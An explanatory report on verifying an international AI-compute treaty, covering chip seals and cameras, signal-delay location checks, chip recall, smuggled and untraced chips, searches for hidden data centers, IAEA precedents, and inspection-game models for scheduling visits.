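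Inspectors can enforce a freeze with seals and cameras. A seal shows that someone has opened a door, but does not stop them from opening it. One common type is a loop of optical fiber with a pattern at its ends that is very hard to reproduce. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they attach the seal and check it against the photograph later. On arrival, inspectors could seal the sampled racks before examining the first chip. They could also leave seals on a rack between visits, since a rack of 72 chips would need a chip replaced only about once every three years, though other parts, such as cables and pumps, would need attention more often.

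Permanent cameras would show who had opened a rack. The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded by the other. They also want each camera to have a cryptographic identity that proves its footage came from that device. Their main worry is that AI-generated video could replace a live feed with fake footage of a compliant facility.

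Nuclear inspectors use a system called Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking, which combines cameras with laser scanners that detect movement across an invisible boundary. An operator would have to defeat both at once. For sites without fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald describe video walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the operator's staff to turn into a certain aisle, open a certain server or hold up a code. A live auditor can ask for things that a prepared video would not contain, but Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check below an in-person visit.

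### Checking location by signal delay

Between visits, inspectors could check that chips are still roughly where they should be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random question, the chip signs its answer, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time means the signing key is at most 100 kilometres away. A reply after three milliseconds proves that the key is within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because the delay may come from the network.

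Researchers have shown a rudimentary version on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They also say an operator could get around the method by slowing a chip's replies to hide its location, using private fiber routes to make a distant chip seem nearer, or taking control of one of the servers. The method also doesn't work for chips in transit or in a warehouse, where the dummy servers in the indictment were.

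Ordinary networks are also erratic, and inspectors have to allow for the slowest honest reply. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that replies do not pass through the operator's computers. They simulated an operator who moves a chip abroad and relays its replies over fiber to an approved radio mast:

| Length of the relay | Replies rejected, ordinary 5G | Replies rejected, low-latency 5G |
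|---|---|---|
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

The timing check works badly over ordinary 5G because each device must wait its turn to transmit, and the wait hides the extra travel time. Over low-latency 5G, which networks can offer for uses such as factory control, the check rejects every reply from 300 kilometres away but only 1% of those from 50 kilometres. Rajaraman and colleagues add a statistical test that flags a chip after nine late replies in a thousand. In their replayed data, it caught every relay of 100 kilometres or more.

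These results come from a simulation with one chip and no other traffic. The simulator lacked some of the low-latency features, and nobody has tried the system with thousands of chips in one building. The system also needs new chips and assumes that the operator cannot tamper with the package. Even if it works, it will show that a chip has left the country but not that it has moved to a nearby building, so inspectors would still need a freeze and seals for nearby sites.

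Fingerprint tests do not yet combine well with location checks based on signal delay. If an operator could finish Tee and Happel's 2.9-second test in 1% less time, perhaps by running the chip faster, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the chip about 2,900 kilometres away. Tee and Happel recognise that a remote check depends on a test that always takes almost exactly the same time. An inspector beside the chip does not have this problem.

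### Asking for the chip back

Inspectors could also require owners to send chips to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests that give owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. This would require a central register of chips and owners. To limit disruption, the US government could lend owners replacements from a reserve stock. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

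This is a strong test of whether chips have disappeared. If 5% of an owner's chips had gone abroad, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If nine out of ten had gone, as may have happened at Company-1, two requests would have a 99% chance. The test would also catch replicas if the embassy could power them on. The deadline is too long to prove by itself that a chip was in the right country, since a cargo flight from southern China to Singapore takes only about four hours. But the owner would still have to get the chip through customs at both ends, and Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records show where it collected the parcel.

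Return requests are much weaker for finding out what a chip has computed, because the owner knows exactly which chips the inspectors want and has a day or two alone with them. In the table of sample sizes, r could then be as large as the whole sample. The result would be only as reliable as the chip's protection against log tampering and the checks for substitute chips.

Shavit's proposal for a neutral inspection site has the same gap if the operator packs and ships the server. The gap closes if an inspector, or an official from a country both sides trust, seals the server in its rack within minutes of naming it and travels with it. The inspector should also watch the operator remove the storage drives.

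At a neutral site, inspectors can test a chip in a room that blocks radio signals, which rules out a hidden link to the real chip elsewhere. They can also spend longer on the fingerprint and use microscopes and X-ray machines that would be awkward to bring to the data center. The operator loses the use of relatively few machines. Even if inspectors had to remove the whole eight-chip server for every sampled chip, a sample of 58 would put at most 464 chips out of service, or 0.2% of the reference facility.

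## What if some of the chips are not on the inspectors' list?

A random draw covers only the declared inventory, so it cannot select an unlisted chip. Even if inspectors examined all 200,000 listed chips in the reference facility, they would learn nothing about a run on other chips.

An operator could finish the reference run in a year with as few as 15,900 unlisted H100s and no listed chips. This assumes that each chip runs at peak speed, performing about 3.15×10^22 operations in a year. Real training runs are slower. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would require about 28,000 chips for a year.

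An operator with fewer unlisted chips, or less time, could combine them with listed ones. The reference run needs 64,300 chips for 90 days, and each unlisted chip takes the place of a listed one, so the involved share falls in proportion:

| Unlisted chips in the run | Listed chips in the run | Involved share of the list | Detection with 6 chips | Sample for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64,300 | 32% | 90% | 6 |
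| 32,150 | 32,150 | 16% | 65% | 14 |
| 57,870 | 6,430 | 3.2% | 18% | 71 |
| 63,657 | 643 | 0.3% | 2% | 714 |
| 64,300 | 0 | 0% | 0% | No sample is enough |

If a training run uses some unlisted chips, inspectors can compensate by sampling more of the listed ones, but no sample from the list can detect a run that uses only unlisted chips. An operator with enough unlisted chips for the whole run therefore has no reason to use listed ones, which would only add to the risk of detection. An operator with too few has to choose between a slower run on unlisted chips alone and a faster run that includes listed chips and is more likely to be detected.

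### How many chips are untraced?

There is no worldwide register of AI chips, so a treaty would have to start from what owners declare and compare it with estimates of how many chips there are. Most chips have well-known owners. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI assigns another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips is about 15 times as many as the reference run uses in 90 days.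 But a chip without a publicly known owner is not necessarily hidden, and one operator is unlikely to hold all the unaccounted-for chips.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace because sales records place them in the wrong country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100s in public allegations of diverted or missing chips, reduces that number because some claims may be false, and scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000.

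The two results are close, but each range spans a factor of about ten, so their agreement is weak evidence. The first method depends heavily on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second follows a model by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

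SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has a higher estimate. It believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into 1.5 million chips by assuming that they are all B200s and that the figure covers only the chips' rated power. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count or explained its conversion. If its figure covered whole data centers, which Epoch AI estimates draw roughly twice as much power as their chips, the chip count would be about half as large.

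Trade records show other gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Using records that name the chips, C4ADS, an American nonprofit, traced only 56 chips bought by Chinese institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

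Nvidia calls chip diversion insignificant. Its spokesperson put it at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. Even half a percent of 20 million chips is 100,000, more than the reference run needs.

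China could declare its smuggled chips under a treaty, which would put them on the inspectors' list, but other states could not check that declaration against sales records. If China declared none of them, even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be enough chips for four reference runs at once.

### Old chips and exempt chips

A register that began today would also miss chips sold earlier unless their owners reported them. These chips' share of the world's AI computing power will shrink quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and the register covered every new chip, older chips would make up about 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. But the old chips would still work, so a training run of a given size would be no harder to do on them than it is now.

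Exemptions have the same effect as gaps in the list. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remain a small part of the market. About 2,000 such purchases would supply enough H100s for the reference run in a year, though linking them over slow connections would waste computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests leaving out data centers with few AI chips, but warns that sites with 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Four such sites could complete the reference run in a year.

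Lower limits on training make small exemptions more dangerous. Just 32 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in a year. They would fill two sites of the largest size that owners would not have to register. The hardware would cost $1.6 million, according to Rahman's simulator.

Chips that are exempt from logging could also do a training run undetected while in plain view. Suppose the operator of the reference facility sets aside 50,000 chips for climate simulations, which Shavit would exempt from logging for now. At peak speed, these chips could complete the reference run in 116 days. Inspectors would find every chip in its proper rack but, without logs, would learn nothing about the run.

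### Counting chips at the source

Shavit's argument for a register, that few factories can make such chips, still holds. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could track every new chip from these plants to its data center, and that governments could halt production at any plant inspectors could not track.

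Baker describes how inspectors could check whether a factory makes more chips than it reports. They could install instruments on its machines to count output, and compare its purchases of materials with its reported production. They could also stay at the exits permanently and check what leaves. To find unreported machines, they would search the plant and compare its rooms with the building plans. To find secret factories, they would use equipment suppliers' sales records and satellite images. Because each chip of a given design needs the same amount of memory, they could also compare reported chip production with memory makers' sales.

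The register then has to track each chip. Baker suggests cameras and GPS devices for shipments, and a minimum time that a warehouse must hold chips before shipping them. Without that minimum, a warehouse could always claim that it had just shipped the chips inspectors wanted to see. Under CNAS's proposal, owners would report every resale, loss and destruction to the US Commerce Department.

An operator could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. CNAS estimates that about 5% of data-center chips fail each year, which is about a million a year on a register of 20.2 million. If 1.6% of the failure reports were false, an operator could gather the 15,900 chips needed for a slow reference run. Baker therefore wants owners either to destroy chips in front of inspectors or to store discarded chips until they are obsolete.

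### Checking that listed chips are present

In Baker's "diversion detection inspections", the operator must produce a random sample of the listed chips, which would show whether chips have left the sites where the register places them. The usual sample-size formula applies, with the number of missing chips in place of the number involved in the training run. CNAS calculates that about 230 checks would give a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips had disappeared from a stock of 1 million. With a register of 20.2 million chips, about 2,900 checks would give the same chance of noticing that 15,900 had disappeared.

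These checks are cheap compared with reading logs and re-running training. CNAS estimates $200 per check, mostly for shipping, because owners would mail their chips in. The program would cost about $11 million a year, including staff and enough capacity for 30,000 checks. Two rounds a year on the larger register would use about a fifth of that capacity.

Inspectors can also use the register to compare totals. Epoch AI, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000, mostly newer B200s, would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, more than the reference run needs. The gap does not prove that anyone smuggled them, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

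Inspectors who check only chips chosen from the list will miss any that are not on it. Baker therefore adds "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors count the chips in server rooms and check whether some of them are on the list. If the reference facility held 15,900 unlisted chips alongside its 200,000 listed ones, picking 31 at random from the racks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. Inspectors would also have to search rooms that supposedly contain no chips, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that staff could not move chips during the visit.

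### Searching for hidden facilities

An operator could avoid all these checks by putting unlisted chips in a building that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for such buildings as a separate task from checking known data centers. The difficulty depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer would see from outside:

| H100s on site | Power | Cooling equipment |
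|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A classifier by Joshua Clymer searched for data centers in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

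The slow reference run is close to that boundary. At the table's ratio, its 15,900 H100s would draw about 16 megawatts. With chips three times as fast, the operator would need only a third as many, and the draw would fall to about 8 megawatts even if each chip were rated at 1,000 watts instead of the H100's 700.

Electricity records could narrow the search for unlisted chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could plausibly account for each one, but they would also have to rule out other steady users of power, such as cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The method requires utilities to cooperate, which a government hiding a site would not allow, and it fails if the site generates its own power.

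Suppliers' records can point to diversion even when nobody knows where the chips went. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer in the Super Micro case lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center space its servers required, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag.

Chips are sometimes visible online. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 restricted Nvidia chips in China Telecom's network through monitoring software that outsiders can often access online, but it could not locate them. A careful operator would take that software offline.

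Researchers disagree about how large a hidden site could be. Rahman says no one can hide a frontier-scale data center, because it uses too much power and space. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a state could train on 100,000 H100s under the sea, at great cost, if it valued secrecy over efficiency. They expect surveillance of shipyards and cable-laying ships would probably expose the project during construction.

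Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground, perhaps in a mine with its own power supply, or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building. Servers could arrive at such a building in normal truck shipments, and its staff would attract no attention. A 100,000-chip site would still need 150 to 200 megawatts, so Rahman's argument is strong at that size. It is much weaker for a 15,900-chip site that takes a year to finish its training run.

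Because of these difficulties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on chip tracking than on searching for secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, and distributed training would let an operator divide the work among many smaller buildings. But tracking cannot find chips that disappeared before it began, so a treaty would depend on searches most heavily in its first years.

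Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as only a supplement to methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### The lesson of Iraq

Iraq came close to a bomb under IAEA inspection before the 1991 Gulf War by working at sites it had not declared. The inspections may have protected the declared material well. Baker found no sign that any state had ever diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's standard agreements. After it invaded Kuwait, Iraq planned to divert uranium from such a site, but gave up when bombing destroyed equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

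The IAEA had little power to look outside declared sites. Under its standard agreements, it could ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but in practice only with credible evidence of a violation, so it rarely did. It also did not use satellite images until the 1990s. It uncovered Iraq's secret sites only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave it much broader powers.

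Governments then strengthened the system with Additional Protocols, which a state can accept on top of its standard agreement. These make it much easier for inspectors to visit a suspected undeclared site, and they cut the notice for some inspections at declared sites from 24 hours to two or less. They also require states to report on uranium mines and mills, which the standard agreements left out, and on amounts of nuclear material previously small enough to be exempt. A chip treaty that exempts small sites could similarly require owners to report them, even if inspectors rarely visit.

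Even with these powers, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker examined Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran, the four countries where the IAEA had investigated suspected sites that turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In the last three, the IAEA learned of the sites mainly from intelligence agencies. Almost all of this happened in states without an Additional Protocol in force, so it does not show what the IAEA could find on its own with the newer powers. But it suggests that a chip inspectorate would depend on tips from governments, which may have their own reasons for accusing a rival.

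Once the IAEA concludes that a state with an Additional Protocol has no secret sites, it inspects the declared ones less often and accepts a lower chance of detection there. It does this because diverted material is less useful to a state with nowhere to process it. That reasoning applies only partly to chips, because an operator can train a forbidden model in a declared data center without moving any chips. Inspectors confident that there were no hidden sites could do fewer checks that listed chips were present, but they would still have to read the logs.

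## How should a limited number of inspections be scheduled against an operator who plans around them?

Inspectors have to travel to read logs, so they can make only a limited number of visits. Under New START, for example, each side could make at most 18 inspections a year. An operator who knows the limit can start a forbidden run the day after a visit, or put it in the building that inspectors visit least.

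Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as "inspection games", in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that has to follow a rule and may gain by breaking it. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at RAND, presents an early one. The inspector can check a fixed number of weapons from an assembly line, or a fixed number of tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of such work.

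### The simplest game

This example covers one facility over one period. The operator either complies or trains a forbidden model, and the inspector either visits or does not, with neither knowing the other's choice. In this first version, a visit always exposes a forbidden run. The payoffs below are invented, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Operator obeys | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, operator 0 | Inspector −4, operator −2 |
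| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, operator 0 | Inspector −10, operator +3 |

Each visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1. Catching a violation is still bad for the inspector, because the treaty has failed to prevent it, but missing one is much worse.

If the inspector always visits, the operator obeys, and the visits look like a waste of money. If the inspector then stops visiting, the operator cheats. So no fixed pair of choices is stable, and the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options.

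If the inspector visits with probability p, the operator expects −2p + 3(1 − p) from cheating and 0 from obeying. The two payoffs are equal at p = 60%. If the operator cheats with probability q, the inspector expects −(1 − q) − 4q from visiting and −10q from staying away. Those payoffs are equal at q = 1/7, or about 14%. At these probabilities, the operator expects 0 and the inspector expects −1.43.

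The inspector's visit rate depends only on the operator's payoffs, and the operator's cheating rate only on the inspector's. If the treaty raised the operator's loss from 2 to 9, the inspector would visit only 25% of the time, and the operator would still cheat one time in seven. Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". Halving the cost of a visit would reduce cheating to one time in fourteen. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the same game to auditing AI systems, cites laboratory experiments that only partly matched the theory. Higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

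### How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

Let G be the operator's gain from an undetected violation and L its loss if inspectors catch it. Cheating gives it G(1 − p) − Lp on average, so it does no better than by obeying when

p ≥ G/(G + L)

Inspections deter an operator only if the gain from an undetected violation is less than p/(1 − p) times the loss from a detected one, where p is the probability of detection. At a 90% detection probability, the gain must be less than nine times the loss. At the IAEA's 50% level, it must be less than the loss, and at the 20% level, less than a quarter of the loss.

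In the reference facility, going from six chips to twelve raises the detection probability from 90% to 99%, which is enough to deter an operator whose gain is up to 99 times its loss from being caught. This assumes that failures are independent. If there is a 50% chance that the operator has a trick that defeats every inspection, no sample will deter an operator whose gain exceeds its loss.

L is harder to estimate than p. Finding a run after it has finished does not take the model away from the operator. If the operator keeps its gain G and pays a penalty F, its net loss is F − G, and the condition becomes p ≥ G/F. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no detection probability meets this condition.

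Raising the penalty also has a drawback if inspectors sometimes accuse honest operators. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) accounts for these false alarms. Rearranged, its condition for deterrence is p ≥ (G + fα)/(G + L), where p is the probability of detecting a violation, G is the operator's gain from an undetected violation, L is its loss from a detected one, α is the probability of a false alarm, and f is an honest operator's loss from a false alarm. If G equals L, 5% of honest operators face a false alarm, and a false alarm hurts them as much as a true one, the required detection probability rises only from 50% to 52.5%.

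False alarms matter more when operators can refuse to join. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, works through a case where AI developers choose whether to take part. On a scale where cheating gains a developer 0.35, with a 50% chance of punishing a cheat and a 6% chance of punishing an honest developer, the penalty has to be at least 1.0 to prevent cheating and at most 4.7 to keep honest developers from leaving. The author says he has no formal training in game theory, and the numbers are only illustrative. But a voluntary treaty does limit how large penalties can be, and better detection is not subject to that limit.

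### Dresher's game: a few visits over many periods

Suppose the inspector has m visits to use over n periods, say three visits over twelve months. The operator can cheat in at most one month, and the inspector catches it only by visiting in that month. The operator sees every visit and knows how many are left. In Dresher's version, the operator gets +1 for cheating undetected, −1 for being caught, and 0 for never cheating. The inspector gets the opposite.

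Let w(n, m) be the operator's expected payoff with n periods and m visits left. With no visits left, the operator can cheat safely, so w(n, 0) = 1. With at least as many visits as periods, the inspector can come every period, so the operator obeys and w(n, m) = 0.

In between, suppose the inspector visits in the first period with probability p. If the operator cheats at once, it expects (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. If it waits, it expects p × w(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × w(n − 1, m), because one period has passed and the inspector may have used a visit. The inspector chooses p to make these equal, which gives

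w(n, m) = [w(n − 1, m − 1) + w(n − 1, m)] / [2 + w(n − 1, m − 1) − w(n − 1, m)]

With one visit for two periods, the inspector visits in the first period with probability (1 + 0)/(2 + 1 − 0) = 1/3, not 1/2, because using the visit then would leave the operator free to cheat in the second period, which a saved visit would deter.

Dresher also found an explicit formula for this payoff. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and let S(n, m) be the sum of C(n, i) for i from 0 to m. Then

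w(n, m) = C(n − 1, m)/S(n, m)

Dresher did not work out the inspector's best odds. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the probability of a visit in the first period as

p = S(n − 1, m − 1)/S(n, m)

Both steps of the proof use Pascal's rule, C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i − 1) + C(n − 1, i). By this rule, S(n, m) = S(n − 1, m − 1) + S(n − 1, m), so 1 − p = S(n − 1, m)/S(n, m). Cheating at once therefore gives [S(n − 1, m) − S(n − 1, m − 1)]/S(n, m). The two sums in the numerator differ only by the term C(n − 1, m), so this equals C(n − 1, m)/S(n, m), which matches the formula. Waiting gives [C(n − 2, m − 1) + C(n − 2, m)]/S(n, m), which equals the same value by Pascal's rule.

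For twelve months, the formula gives:

| Visits in the year | Chance of a visit in the first month | Operator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.18 |
| 9 | 49% | 0.01 |

The payoff is an average score, not a probability, with success counted as 1 and being caught as −1. With three visits, an operator who cheats in the first month has a 22% chance of being caught and a 78% chance of success, so the payoff is about 0.55.

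A harsher penalty lowers these payoffs but never to zero, because the operator can obey until the visits run out and then cheat safely if any months remain. If the operator loses ten times what it could gain when caught, three visits leave it with an expected payoff of 0.05.

A fixed quota like New START's has this weakness. As an extension, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomisation device. If a separate draw each month gave a 50% chance of a visit, an operator whose gain from undetected cheating equals its loss from being caught would gain nothing on average by cheating in any month. It could also never know that the inspector had finished for the year. The average would be six visits a year, the same as in the third row of the table, where the operator still profits. The disadvantage is an uneven workload, since about one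 year in seven would have three visits or fewer, or nine or more.

Von Stengel models an operator who may cheat several times, with a different reward each time. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the last one completes a bomb and is worth the most. His main result is that the inspector's best visit probabilities depend only on how many periods and visits remain, not on how many thefts have already succeeded. The inspector can therefore follow the same plan without knowing what happened in the periods without a visit. The result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward the operator was trying to get, so it would not hold with a flat fine for every violation.

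### Announcing the odds

In the first game, the inspector can do better by announcing its odds and binding itself to them. If it commits to visiting with a probability of 60% or slightly more, the operator can't gain by cheating, so it obeys. The inspector's expected payoff improves from −1.43 to about −0.6, all of it from the visits, while the operator's payoff is still zero. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and von Stengel credits the first analysis of it to Michael Maschler in 1966.

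The announcement has to be binding, because once the inspector expects the operator to obey, each visit looks like a waste of money. An operator who suspects the inspector of skipping visits will start cheating again. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" with odds that the operator can verify. The protocol for choosing chips could also choose inspection dates. The treaty would fix the odds, and a daily draw would decide whether to visit.

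Announcing the odds of a visit helps less when there is a quota. In von Stengel's version of Dresher's game, the operator obeys while the inspector has visits left and cheats once they are gone. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, and the operator gains as much from an undetected violation as it loses from a detected one. With three visits in twelve months, announcing the odds reduces the inspector's expected loss from 0.87 to 0.55. All of the remaining loss comes from the months after the last visit.

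### When chips keep records

Dresher's inspector has to be present in the month of the violation, but a chip inspector can come later because a snapshot from March is still in the log in June. A single visit at the end of the year could expose a run from any month if the records survive and the operator cannot swap the chips.

Repeated visits also raise the chance of detection when a violation leaves lasting evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. Similarly, if a run occupies 3.2% of a facility's chips, one visit that samples six chips has an 18% chance of finding it, and twelve such visits have a 90% chance.

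So most runs on listed chips would eventually be detected, and the more important question is how soon. In the reference case with a limit of 2.5×10^26 FLOP, the operator passes the limit on day 45 and finishes on day 90. Suppose any visit after day 45 exposes the run, so the operator needs 45 days without a visit to finish.

If inspectors come exactly every 90 days, the operator can start a 45-day run over the limit just after a visit and finish before the next one. If they come on random days, averaging one visit in 90 days, there is a 39% chance that a visit interrupts the run, whenever it starts. That would deter an operator whose gain from finishing the run is less than about two-thirds of its loss from being caught. But if inspectors can come every 40 days, a regular schedule is better because it always interrupts the run, whereas random visits with the same average would miss it about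 a third of the time.

Inspectors should therefore visit regularly if they can come often enough to fit a visit into the critical stretch, and otherwise at random. A compromise such as one visit on a random day in each quarter is worse than it looks, because when the visit comes in the first half of the quarter, the operator knows it has at least 45 days without an inspection. The violator in Dresher's game has the same advantage once the inspector has used up the visits. A regular schedule also needs some surprise visits, because operators who know the date can prepare for it.

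Avenhaus and Okada compare games in which time matters with games in which it does not. When early detection has no special value, the inspector need not raise an alarm until the last stage, because waiting only brings more evidence. When time matters, they assume that a violation harms the inspector more the longer it goes undetected, and that the operator is penalized less if it is discovered late. The inspector can then judge a plan by the average number of stages until an alarm when the operator cheats and when it is honest. If each visit has a 90% chance of exposing a run and a 5% chance of a false alarm, these averages are about 1.1 visits and 20 visits.

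Shavit's formula accounts for timing through the monitoring period, but it counts only the chips inspected and leaves out the number of visits. Shortening the period from 45 days to 15 adds only a few chips to the yearly total for the reference run, but raises the number of visits from about 8 to 24. The period should be short enough for a discovery to be useful, which depends on how quickly the other side could respond.

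### A game written for an AI treaty

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development around that response time. Two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to stop, but either could secretly continue. Monitoring finds proof of cheating at random moments, at an average rate that depends on how much the countries spend on it. The proof is useful only if it arrives within the "response window", the time the cheating country needs to get decisively ahead. If it does, the other country resumes development and they race.

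In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and a race 1.0. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if caught, so deterrence requires at least a 32% chance of catching it (0.7/2.2). If the window is twelve months, monitoring needs to produce a finding only once every 31 months on average. If each visit had a 90% chance of success, visits on random dates averaging one every 28 months would be enough.

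Most people would want much more inspection than this. At this level, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, so the treaty relies entirely on the country not wanting to cheat. A 90% chance of stopping a secret advance would require about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

The window also shrinks during the pause because both countries keep building data centers, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. The weaker country would need 12 months to overtake the leader's frozen models if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. The monitoring needed for deterrence roughly doubles, to about one visit every 13 or 14 months. After 19 months of the pause, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating, and either would rather leave.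 Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, but if the cost doubles, the agreement never starts.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on a monitoring cost with no empirical basis. The model also assumes that inspections never produce false alarms. The reason the window shrinks applies more generally, and it suggests that a chip treaty should shorten its monitoring period as the stock of chips grows.

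No published inspection game appears to model chip sampling. In Gan's model, monitoring is a single rate that could come from inspectors, satellites or spies.

### Dividing inspections among sites

An operator also chooses where to cheat. Suppose it has facilities with 100,000, 200,000 and 700,000 chips, and could put the whole reference run in any one of them. Inspectors can examine 33 chips in total. The table gives the number of chips they examine at each site and the chance of catching the run if it is there, assuming that examining any chip used in the run would reveal it.

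| Chips at the site | Involved share | Equal split | Split by size | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64% | 11 chips, over 99.9% | 3 chips, 95% | 3 chips, 95% |
| 200,000 | 32% | 11 chips, 99% | 7 chips, 93% | 6 chips, 90% |
| 700,000 | 9% | 11 chips, 65% | 23 chips, 89% | 24 chips, 90% |

An operator who knows the plan will choose the site with the lowest detection probability in that plan's column, so an equal split gives the inspectors only a 65% chance of detecting the run. To raise the lowest probability as far as possible, inspectors should make the probabilities at the three sites as equal as they can. This means giving each site a sample proportional to −1/ln(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the site's chips involved in the run. Sampling in proportion to site size is almost as good and much easier to explain. If the operator could also divide the run among the sites,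 its best division would lower the detection probability to about 88% under either of these two plans.

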